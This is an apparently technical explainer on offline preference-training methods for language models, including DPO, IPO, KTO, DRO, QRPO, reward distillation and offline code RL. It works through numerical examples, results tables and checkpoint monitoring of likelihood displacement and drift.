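The weight in DPO gets smaller but never reaches zero. If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy under this loss then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about 51% of the time, and a pair with a single label is always unanimous.

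The same paper argues that RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model usually underfits the labels, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

#### A fixed target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

( log( preferred / rejected ) under the policy − log( preferred / rejected ) under the reference − 1/(2τ) )².

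Here τ has the same role as β. The loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratio exceeds the reference's by 1/(2τ), and it rises if the difference grows larger. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and the labels are unanimous, the preferred response ends with a probability of 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1. DPO would move this probability towards 100% in every case.

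The position of τ matters when writing the code. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the target as β/2 but describes a larger β as stronger regularization, even though a larger β in that formula would move the policy further from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses 1/(2τ), as the original paper does.

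*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed margin over the reference can leave a pair in the wrong order. If the rejected response is 100 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference and τ is 0.5, it is still about 37 times as likely under a policy that meets the target exactly.

IPO's solution also depends on which responses the dataset compares, as the explicit formula in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. In the example, with τ = 1, IPO widens the log-ratio between A and B by 0.23 if the pairs compare only A and B, and by 0.20 if all three responses appear equally often. DPO with β = 1 would widen it by 1 in both cases if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

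#### A hinge and a likelihood term

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) takes the reference policy out of the comparison. Its loss on a pair is

max( 0, δ − log( preferred / rejected ) under the policy ),

so updates stop once the preferred response is e^δ times as likely as the rejected one. With δ = 1, that factor is 2.7. To hold the policy near its starting point, SLiC adds an ordinary language-modelling loss on responses from the reference. This is a forward-KL pull.

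#### Single labels instead of pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do away with pairs altogether. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. The name comes from two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss as

desirable response: λ_D × ( 1 − σ( β × (log-ratio − z) ) )
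undesirable response: λ_U × σ( β × (log-ratio − z) ).

The log-ratio compares the policy's probability of the response with the reference's. The reference point z is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. Computing z exactly would require samples from the policy, so an offline run can only approximate it from stored responses. The trainer can adjust λ_D and λ_U to compensate for an excess of one label.

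KTO's push on a response is strongest when the response's log-ratio equals z and weakens as the log-ratio moves away from z in either direction. A desirable response with β × (log-ratio − z) = −4 gets only about 7% of the maximum push, whereas a DPO pair with a margin of −4 gets 98% of its maximum. KTO therefore learns little from responses whose labels strongly contradict the policy, which helps if those labels are wrong but hurts if they are right.

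| Method | Labels | How it differs from DPO | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | – | Never quite, if all labels agree |
| IPO | Pairs | Squared loss with a fixed target | At a log-ratio 1/(2τ) above the reference's |
| SLiC | Pairs | Hinge on the policy's own probabilities, plus a likelihood term | Once the preferred response is e^δ times as likely |
| KTO | Single responses | Compares each response with z instead of with another response | Fades as the log-ratio moves away from z |

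Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they split the same pairs into single examples. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. In a separate comparison, DPO did better than SLiC, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. Lambert, writing later, thinks the choice of loss matters far less than the base model and the data. He lists several open models from 2025 that used DPO or a close relative, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. He regards DPO as a way to get a solid model, but not the best one.

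### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Many people call DPO and RLHF equivalent because of this derivation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly. They extend the result to other preferences, provided that RLHF uses the reward function that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss and that this function is finite. It isn't finite when labels are unanimous, because the best fit would be an infinite difference in reward.

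Both proofs compare the best possible policies under each objective, given unlimited data. They also require preference comparisons that include every response the reference policy can produce. In Song and colleagues' terms, the implicit reward must be accurate for every response, whereas supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

#### Two policies with the same loss

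Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, and 73% of the labels favour A, as the true rewards imply. With β = 1, any policy whose implicit reward for A is 1 higher than for B then minimizes the DPO loss. Here are two such policies.

| | Optimal policy | C-heavy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.757, 0.223, 0.020 | 0.076, 0.022, 0.902 |
| Ratio of A to B | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DPO loss, averaged over the labels | 0.58 | 0.58 |
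| KL(policy \|\| reference) | 0.15 | 1.78 |
| Expected reward | 0.74 | −0.83 |

The C-heavy policy gives A and B a tenth of their optimal probabilities and the rest to C. This leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, and DPO depends only on that ratio. So does IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both losses control the ratio of two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-response case in which IPO has infinitely many solutions.

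Neither more pairs of A and B nor tests on held-out pairs of the same kind would help, because both policies rank A and B identically. A single fresh sample from the C-heavy policy would probably help, because it has a 90% chance of being C. If it were C, the trainer would see, even without a score, that the policy is now nine times as likely as the reference to produce C. A score of −1 would show that the change was for the worse.

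Training might not reach the C-heavy policy, even though the loss permits it. If each response has its own logit and training starts at the reference, DPO raises A's logit by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. The resulting policy is (0.706, 0.208, 0.086), with an expected reward of 0.62. A language model has no separate logit for each response, so updates on A and B can also raise or lower C's probability.

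Losses that depend on each response's own probability can distinguish these two policies. SLiC's likelihood term penalizes the C-heavy policy for making both A and B ten times less likely. KTO, with A labelled desirable, B undesirable and all its constants set to 1, gives a total loss of 0.76 for the optimal policy and 0.98 for the C-heavy one. But if we swap the optimal policy's probabilities for B and C, giving (0.757, 0.020, 0.223), the KTO loss improves to 0.54 even though the expected reward falls to 0.53. Because B is labelled undesirable, moving probability away from it lowers the loss even when that probability goes to a worse response.

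### The coverage that each method needs

Song and colleagues turn this kind of example into a theorem. They assume that the reference policy generated the data and that the learned reward, implicit or explicit, has a mean squared error of at most ε on such data. Their bounds on how far each method falls short of the best RLHF objective are

DPO: a constant × C(all policies) × √ε
RLHF: a constant × C(policies near the reference) × √ε.

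Each C is the coverage coefficient for the stated set of policies. "Near the reference" means within a KL divergence of 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

The proof that DPO needs the stronger condition uses three responses, only two of which the reference produces. The example policy's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by √ε. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the policy gives each of them e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Because the reference never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity, even though the implicit reward is off by only 0.1 on every response in the data. A similar argument applies to IPO.

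RLHF avoids this outcome because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples and its reward model has a limited range. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a reward model trained only on comparisons of A and B scores both correctly but can't give a score above 1, so at worst it gives C a 1 as well. The RLHF optimum is then (0.669, 0.197, 0.134), with an expected reward of 0.54. That is worse than 0.74, but C gets 13% of the probability instead of 90%.

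This proof relies heavily on the limited range of the reward scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unlimited scores could fail in the same way as DPO. They consider the assumption fair because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, while nothing comparable limits the implicit reward. The result also describes a worst case, since it shows that a terrible policy with a small error exists, but not that DPO training will produce it.

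Neither bound gives a usable number for real language models. A typical 200-token response is so improbable under the reference that DPO's coefficient can exceed 10⁶⁰. RLHF's coefficient is never larger than DPO's, but it can also be enormous. Song and colleagues' HyPO adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, which removes the infinite divergence in theory. HyPO still performed worse than online RLHF, which suggests to them that coverage doesn't fully explain the gap and that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

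### How preferences can carry over to unseen responses

These arguments leave out generalization between similar responses. Song and colleagues analyse a simple case in which both the true reward and the policy's logits are weighted sums of known features. In this case, the data need to cover the features but not every possible response.

Suppose a policy has one feature, politeness, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and training can change only the weight on this feature. Training on A and B sets the weight to 1, which multiplies A's reference probability by e and C's by 1/e before rescaling. The result is the optimal policy, (0.757, 0.223, 0.020), even though C never appeared in the data. The coverage measure for such models divides the average squared feature under the target policy by its average in the data. For a policy that always answers C, this measure is 1 / 0.5 = 2, whereas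 the ratio of probabilities would be infinite.

Now suppose that the feature is the number of bold headings, and that A has one, B has none and C has five. The same labels give a weight of 1, but the policy becomes (0.082, 0.024, 0.894). If readers like each extra heading as much as the first, C is the best response, and DPO has found it even though the data contain no example of it. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can raise the probability of the best response when it is absent from the data, while lowering the probability of every response in the data. Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of preferred responses, is therefore not always a bad sign.

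If readers like one heading but dislike five, so that C's reward is −1, the expected reward is −0.81, almost as low as the C-heavy policy's. The coverage measure is still finite, at 25 / 0.5 = 50, but the guarantee no longer applies because the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Geng and colleagues' model that made nearly every word a heading behaved this way. The guarantee also fails if C has a feature that neither A nor B has, since comparing A with B can't reveal how that feature affects the reward.

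Song and colleagues do not claim that a policy always extrapolates correctly. Even in their linear case, a small error can make the policy favour a response close to the best one, which does little harm because that response is nearly as good. Nobody knows in advance which features a language model will use to tell preferred from rejected responses, or whether people's preferences follow those features beyond the range of the data. In the heading example, A and B end up with the same probabilities whether C is the best or worst response, so the trainer has to read or score some of the policy's own outputs to find out which it is.

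## Putting reward scores back into offline training

A comparison label records which response won, but not by how much. If a reward model scores one pair of responses 9.0 and 8.9 and another pair 9.0 and 2.0, both pairs get the same label. At the start of training, DPO gives both the same push. A trainer who still has the scores can fit the policy to their difference instead:

loss = ( score difference − implicit-reward difference )².

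The targets are now 0.1 and 7.0. With β = 1, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's should be 1.1 times the reference's in the first pair and about 1,100 times in the second. β must match the scale of the scores, because with β = 0.1 the second factor would be e⁷⁰.

The REBEL algorithm uses this loss, as Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. REBEL was introduced as an iterative method, but it also works on stored pairs. Like DPO, it fixes only the ratio of two probabilities, so data on A and B alone cannot rule out the C-heavy policy.

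### Filtering and weighting

The simplest way to use scores is to fine-tune on the responses above a cutoff. This needs only one scored response per prompt, but it discards the low-scoring ones and helps only if the remaining responses are better than the model's own. Matrenok and colleagues took an 8B Llama model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuned it on the preferred responses. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 18.1 to 23.0 after training on Magpie-Air, a dataset written by a stronger model, but fell to 9.8 after training on UltraFeedback. On LeetCode programming problems, fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered the average pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%.

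A softer version keeps every response and weights its likelihood loss by exp(score / β), much as advantage-weighted regression does. For A, B and C with β = 1, the weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37. The best-fitting probabilities are (0.757, 0.223, 0.020), the RLHF optimum, if the stored responses come from the reference policy, and (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) if they come from a source that produced all three equally often. Because the weights are always positive, training makes C more likely when it is the only stored response to a prompt, however low its score.

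### Targets for single responses

A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down judges one response, not a pair. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, designed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for such data. Its loss is

½ × ( reward − V(prompt) − β × log( policy probability / reference probability ) )².

V is a second network that learns to estimate β × log Z for each prompt. Its correct value in the example is 0.59, so the target implicit rewards are 0.41 for A, −0.59 for B and −1.59 for C. If V has learned from other prompts what reward to expect, training now lowers the probability of a stored C even when the dataset has no better response to the same prompt.

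The trainer can't leave V out or replace it with a constant, even though V resembles the baseline in a policy-gradient method. In on-policy training, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average step. With the stored file, which held A, B and C in equal shares, subtracting 0.4 changes their average logit steps by +0.07, +0.03 and −0.09 respectively. The wrong baseline therefore pushes the policy in a wrong direction, and more data won't correct this.

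Richemond and colleagues prove that the correct policy and V are the only optimum if the behaviour policy can produce the same responses as the reference. Without that condition, V can offset a bad policy's error in the loss. For example, if the data contain only A and B, the C-heavy policy reaches zero loss with V = 2.89.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using another language model as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. DRO had the actual scores, while KTO had only a good-or-bad label derived from them. Using one network for both the policy and the value function V, instead of separate networks, lowered DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5%. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few tasks and only small models.

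#### Replacing scores with quantiles

Matrenok and colleagues avoid learning V by changing the reward so that Z has a known value. Estimating Z from samples is impractical for ordinary scores because the average of exp(score / β) depends mostly on rare, very high scores. They calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples when scores are normally distributed and β = 0.1.

Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale. Z then equals β × (e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, and the loss becomes a plain squared error that needs no second network.

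With β = 0.1, a response better than anything the reference produces should become 10 times as likely, and a median response about 15 times less likely. A response at the 0.77 quantile should keep the same probability. Two responses at the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles should become about 6 and 9 times as likely, whereas DPO would make the first less likely because it lost the comparison.

A loss with a known Z also constrains the policy more than the other losses do. If the trainer knew that log Z was 0.59 in the original example, zero loss would require probabilities of 0.757 for A and 0.223 for B, leaving 0.020 for C. In a language model, this would limit the total probability of all unseen responses but not determine how it was divided among them.

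QRPO estimates quantiles by generating and scoring between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, so it is not strictly offline, although all the sampling happens before training starts. With one reference response, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, which loses most of the detail in the scores. One was still enough on Magpie-Air, where the training responses came from a stronger model, but using more helped when the training responses came from the reference policy.

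Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method and used the same reward model for the scores and the preference labels. Their baselines included SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length and uses no reference policy. The figures below are length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

| Starting model and data | Start | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
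| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO's advantage is clear on Llama and mostly absent on Mistral. On LeetCode, where the score was the share of tests that a program passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. REBEL did no better than DPO in these experiments, so keeping the size of the score differences, which DPO's labels leave out, was not enough to improve results. On UltraFeedback, most methods did best after the researchers replaced the stored responses with new ones from the starting model, so that comparison is weaker evidence about training on a truly fixed dataset.

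Training on the scores did reduce length bias. The reward model had been trained to counteract a preference for long answers. Policies trained on its scores with QRPO or REBEL showed little link between length and implicit reward, while the link was clear in policies trained with DPO or SimPO on labels derived from the same scores. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting scores to labels loses the correction for length.

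### Values for individual tokens

A score for a whole response doesn't show which token lowered it. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduces ILQL, which applies IQL to text and treats each token as an action. Value backups carry the final score to earlier tokens, so in principle the learner can combine parts of different stored dialogues.

ILQL imitates the behaviour policy and, instead of training a new policy on the learned values, uses them to adjust the token probabilities during generation. Suppose two next tokens have behaviour probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second token's value is 3 higher. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of the token's value and rescaling raises the second token's probability from 0.1 to 0.69. A token that the behaviour policy never uses keeps a probability of zero, but a rare token can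 still become the most likely one if its value is badly overestimated. ILQL therefore adds a CQL-style penalty to keep the values calibrated.

Few researchers have followed this route. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that value-based methods and bootstrapping remain largely unexplored in RL for language models, even though both are well established in other areas of RL.

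| Method | Data needed for each prompt | What the score determines |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | One response with a score or success flag | Whether training includes the response |
| Weighted likelihood | One scored response | How strongly the policy imitates it |
| Score-difference regression | Two scored responses | The ratio of their probabilities |
| DRO | One scored response | The response's own probability, given a learned V |
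| QRPO | One scored response, plus new scored samples from the reference | The response's own probability, given a known Z |
| ILQL | One scored response or dialogue | The values that adjust each token during generation |

### Getting scores from a reward model

Someone who has only preference pairs can fit a reward model to them, score the stored responses and use the scores as training targets. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) does this with the score-difference loss. The reward model scores the responses once, before policy training, and can be larger than the policy. Because its scores are finite, the target margin between two responses is also finite, even if every label prefers the same one.

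The reward model can make the existing labels easier to use, although it adds no information about people's preferences. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contrast a complete answer with a slightly incomplete one, and 730 labels favour the complete answer. DPO may fit every label separately, including the 270 that favour the incomplete answer. A reward model that has learned the general effect of completeness would give all 1,000 pairs a preference probability near 73%. This provides a graded label for each pair and averages out the noise in the original labels. The reward model can also score pairs that nobody has labelled. These benefits disappear if it memorizes individual labels too.

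The reward model's scores are unreliable for responses unlike those it learned from. If the pairs compare only A and B, its score for C is a guess, and distillation trains the policy to match that guess. If C's score is 3, the policy that matches the scores exactly produces C 53% of the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation reaches the RLHF optimum, but this optimum is for the reward function that supplies the scores, and the proof requires data that cover every possible pair of responses.

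To limit the damage from a bad guess, they propose training several reward models and choosing the policy with the best worst-case result, measured as the improvement over the reference minus the KL penalty. Suppose two models' scores match on A and B but are −1 and 3 for C. The best worst-case policy is (0.695, 0.205, 0.100). A gains probability from B because both models score A higher, and C stays at its reference probability because its two scores differ. This safeguard would fail if both models overrated C.

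In practice, they approximate this policy by matching whichever reward model fits best in each batch and adding a forward-KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference. They tested it on summarization, using datasets that varied in how often the longer summary was preferred, from 20% to 80% of comparisons. One version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length preferences. Distillation, especially with the pessimistic term, did better than DPO and IPO when the data had a length bias, and about equally well when it didn't.

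### Why a policy is a worse judge than a reward model

DPO also produces a reward model, since the policy's implicit reward can rank responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this implicit reward model with an explicit one trained from the same starting model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model applies a linear layer to its internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit model uses the probabilities of the individual tokens.

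The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then tested how often each ranked the preferred response higher. The explicit models were usually more accurate on new UltraFeedback pairs, including when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But the implicit models did equally well or better on mathematics and code, which the training data did not represent.

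Razin and colleagues found evidence against one proposed explanation, that the implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, because these are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not generate a single correct route.

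Their theory explains how this is possible. A policy can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct route once in 10¹² attempts, the trained policy may still produce one only about once in 45 million.

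Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. Training on "The meeting is at noon" raises the probability of those particular words. "We meet at 12" means the same, but its implicit reward may not change or may even fall. An explicit reward model can give both sentences similar rewards if its internal representations of them are similar.

### Does the preference model explain the advantage of iterative training?

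In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that the explicit preference model is a key reason iterative DPO beats offline DPO. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the next round. Iterative DPO therefore adds both fresh responses and an explicit preference model to offline DPO.

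The controlled experiment used dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with 4,700 training prompts. A 7B reward model, whose preferences were treated as the true ones, relabelled the data and later judged the results. The policy and the explicit preference model started from the same 2.8B Pythia model. The explicit model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses. When labels were randomly flipped, the implicit model could memorize them but the explicit one could not, which suggests that the explicit model is less prone to fitting noise.

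Zhang and colleagues then passed the explicit model's judgements to an offline policy. Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), uses DPO's cross-entropy loss but replaces the label of 1 for the preferred response with

α + (1 − α) × preference probability from the explicit model.

With α = 1, the loss is the same as DPO's. With α = 0 and reward differences of 0.1 and 7.0, as in the two pairs at the start, the loss is lowest at margins of 0.1 and 7.0. With α = 0.5, those margins become 1.2 and 7.7 because the original label still counts for half. This protects against a mistaken preference model, but it overstates the preference when the two rewards are close.

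Each win rate below is the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. The reward gain is the improvement in reward over the starting model.

| Method | Win rate | Reward gain | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Distillation with the score-difference loss | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 |
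| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, with 42% less training time. By these figures, it closes half the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in reward. This supports the claim that the explicit model matters, but fresh responses could still have a large effect. An iterative run that scored responses with the policy's implicit reward would better separate the two effects. The setting also suited the explicit model, because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula it assumes.

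Noisy labels reversed the ranking of DP3O and iterative DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 54.4%. With 45% flipped, DP3O won 39.9% and iterative DPO won 11.3%, leaving the iterative policy much worse than the starting model. Each round had trained it on responses chosen by an inaccurate judge. A fixed dataset limits this damage because the judge only relabels existing responses, so the policy isn't rewarded for finding new ones that exploit the judge's errors.

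The gains were smaller on 7B and 8B models trained with UltraFeedback. On Mistral, DP3O had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 17.6, against 15.1 for DPO and 16.6 for score-difference distillation. On Llama 3, DP3O scored 19.3, against 18.2 for DPO and 17.3 for score-difference distillation. Mathematics accuracy on GSM8K still fell with DP3O, from 28.1% to 23.5% on Mistral and from 46.3% to 43.3% on Llama 3.

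### Offline training on stored programs

Code often comes with a trustworthy score because someone has already run it. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) used 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a public collection that records the result of running each program. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test, −0.1 if it failed a test, −0.5 if it crashed or ran out of time, and −1 if it did not compile.

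They trained the policy directly because earlier work had found that ILQL could become unstable during generation. Each training group contained four submissions to one problem, including at least one correct and one incorrect. A submission's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other three, rescaled within the group. If the four submissions each receive a different reward, their advantages before rescaling are 1.53, 0.07, −0.47 and −1.13. The loss multiplies each submission's negative log-probability by its advantage, as in online policy-gradient training, but uses no new samples or importance weights.

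Anand and colleagues argue that human-written code is close to on-policy for a model pretrained on such code. In support of this, the model usually ranked the next token in a stored program at or near the top at the start of offline training. Whole programs can still be very improbable, like any long response.

The table shows the share of MBPP problems (simple Python tasks) that each model solved on the first attempt, at its best learning rate. Each run lasted ten epochs (passes through the data) on one GPU.

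| Model | Before | Best (epoch) | After ten epochs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 0.5B | 0% | 48% (4) | 2% | 35 min |
| Qwen Coder 1.5B | 13% | 54% (2) | 0% | 2 h 32 min |
| Qwen Coder 7B | 64% | 79% (1) | 0% | 2 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 56% | 57% (5) | 57% | 2 h 45 min |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 3% | 34% (4) | 11% | 5 h 32 min |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% (1) | 0% | 6 h 23 min |

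The largest gains came from models that could barely do the task at first. In the examples from the 0.5B model, it repeated the question and continued with nonsense before training, so part of its gain may come from learning to answer with code. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted submissions might achieve much of that part. The 7B Qwen model's rise from 64% to 79% after about 17 minutes is stronger evidence that training improved programming ability. The best epochs and learning rates were also chosen on MBPP itself, which inflates the peak scores. On APPS, a harder test, the 0.5B model gained between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points at the first attempt, depending on the difficulty level.

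Five of the six models lost most or all of their gains by the tenth epoch. A low learning rate avoided this collapse but also prevented improvement. At 2 × 10⁻⁶, the 0.5B model stayed at 0% throughout. In runs that collapsed, the log-probabilities of the stored tokens became extremely uneven. Their variance ended above 3,000 in two of these runs, but below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates. The model's preference for other tokens over those in the incorrect programs usually grew fastest, which Anand and colleagues see as a main contributor to the collapse.

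Such a failure is likely because the loss for a program with a negative advantage falls without limit as the program's probability approaches zero. In online training, the policy would soon stop producing that program, which would end the updates that lower its probability, but offline training repeats the stored program in every epoch. The squared losses in DRO and QRPO set a finite target for each response, so they increase if the response's probability falls too low.

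Anand and colleagues also replaced the submissions with others from CodeNet for the same problems, and the 0.5B model's best score rose from 42% to 46%. However, the first stage of that experiment used the same model and learning rate as the run that had reached 48%, so the four-point gain could be ordinary variation between runs.

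## Detecting and limiting drift during preference training

Most of the code models in Anand and colleagues' experiments peaked within a few passes through the data and then collapsed. A model's performance can also peak early in preference training, and the loss may keep falling afterwards. To detect the peak, the trainer has to save checkpoints often and measure more than the loss at each one.

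### What to log at each checkpoint

Some measurements need only the stored pairs. The trainer should record the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately, because the margin between them can grow whether the preferred log-probability rises or both fall. Accuracy on held-out pairs is the share in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. It shows whether the policy still distinguishes preferred from rejected responses, but it does not predict the quality of the policy's own outputs.

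The other measurements need fresh outputs. At every checkpoint, the policy answers the same few hundred prompts. The trainer uses the answers to estimate KL(policy || reference), records their length, and has a person or a judge model compare some of them with the starting model's answers. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small change between checkpoints may be noise. The policy never trains on these outputs, so training remains offline.

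| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred up, rejected down, judged quality up | Training is working | Continue |
| Both down, judged quality up | The policy has moved to other good responses | Continue, but read answers to sensitive prompts |
| Both down, judged quality down | Probability has moved to worse responses | Return to an earlier checkpoint and look for very similar pairs |
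| Margin and KL up, judged quality flat or down | Over-optimization | Stop earlier or raise β |
| Length up, no gain over answers of similar length | The policy is exploiting a length bias | Compare the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the data |
| KL near zero, judged quality flat | Too little training, or a policy held too close to the reference | Train longer or lower β |

### How the loss can fall while outputs get worse

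Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response from −200 to −220 and that of the rejected response from −205 to −265. The implicit rewards are then −2 and −6. The margin has risen from 0 to 4, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.018. Yet the preferred response is about 500 million times less likely than before. Other responses have gained the lost probability, and the loss does not depend on their quality.

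Lowering the rejected response's probability is also an easier way to reduce the loss than raising the preferred one's. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a preferred response with a probability of 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.1. Raising the preferred response's probability to 1 would widen the log-ratio by only 0.9, while cutting the rejected one's to 0.001 would widen it by 4.6. Further cuts can widen it without limit.

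This explains why the rejected response becomes so much less likely, but not why the preferred one also becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces the preferred response's decline to the way a language model represents its outputs. The model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state, then computes each token's logit as the dot product of the hidden state and that token's own vector.

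Suppose these vectors have only one entry, which is +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. Increasing the hidden state by 1 changes the logits by +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never.

| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
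| Start | 85% | 10% | 5% | 8.5 |
| After a move of 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 23 |
| After a move of 2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 63 |

The ratio improves at every step, but the model ends up giving the opposite answer. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which push No up, and real vectors have thousands of entries, but the same calculation applies. When two tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

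### Likelihood displacement in practice

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To test how little data can cause it, they trained three models with DPO, using a single prompt per run. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs with different prompts, and the second figure is the lowest value during training.

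| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
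| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

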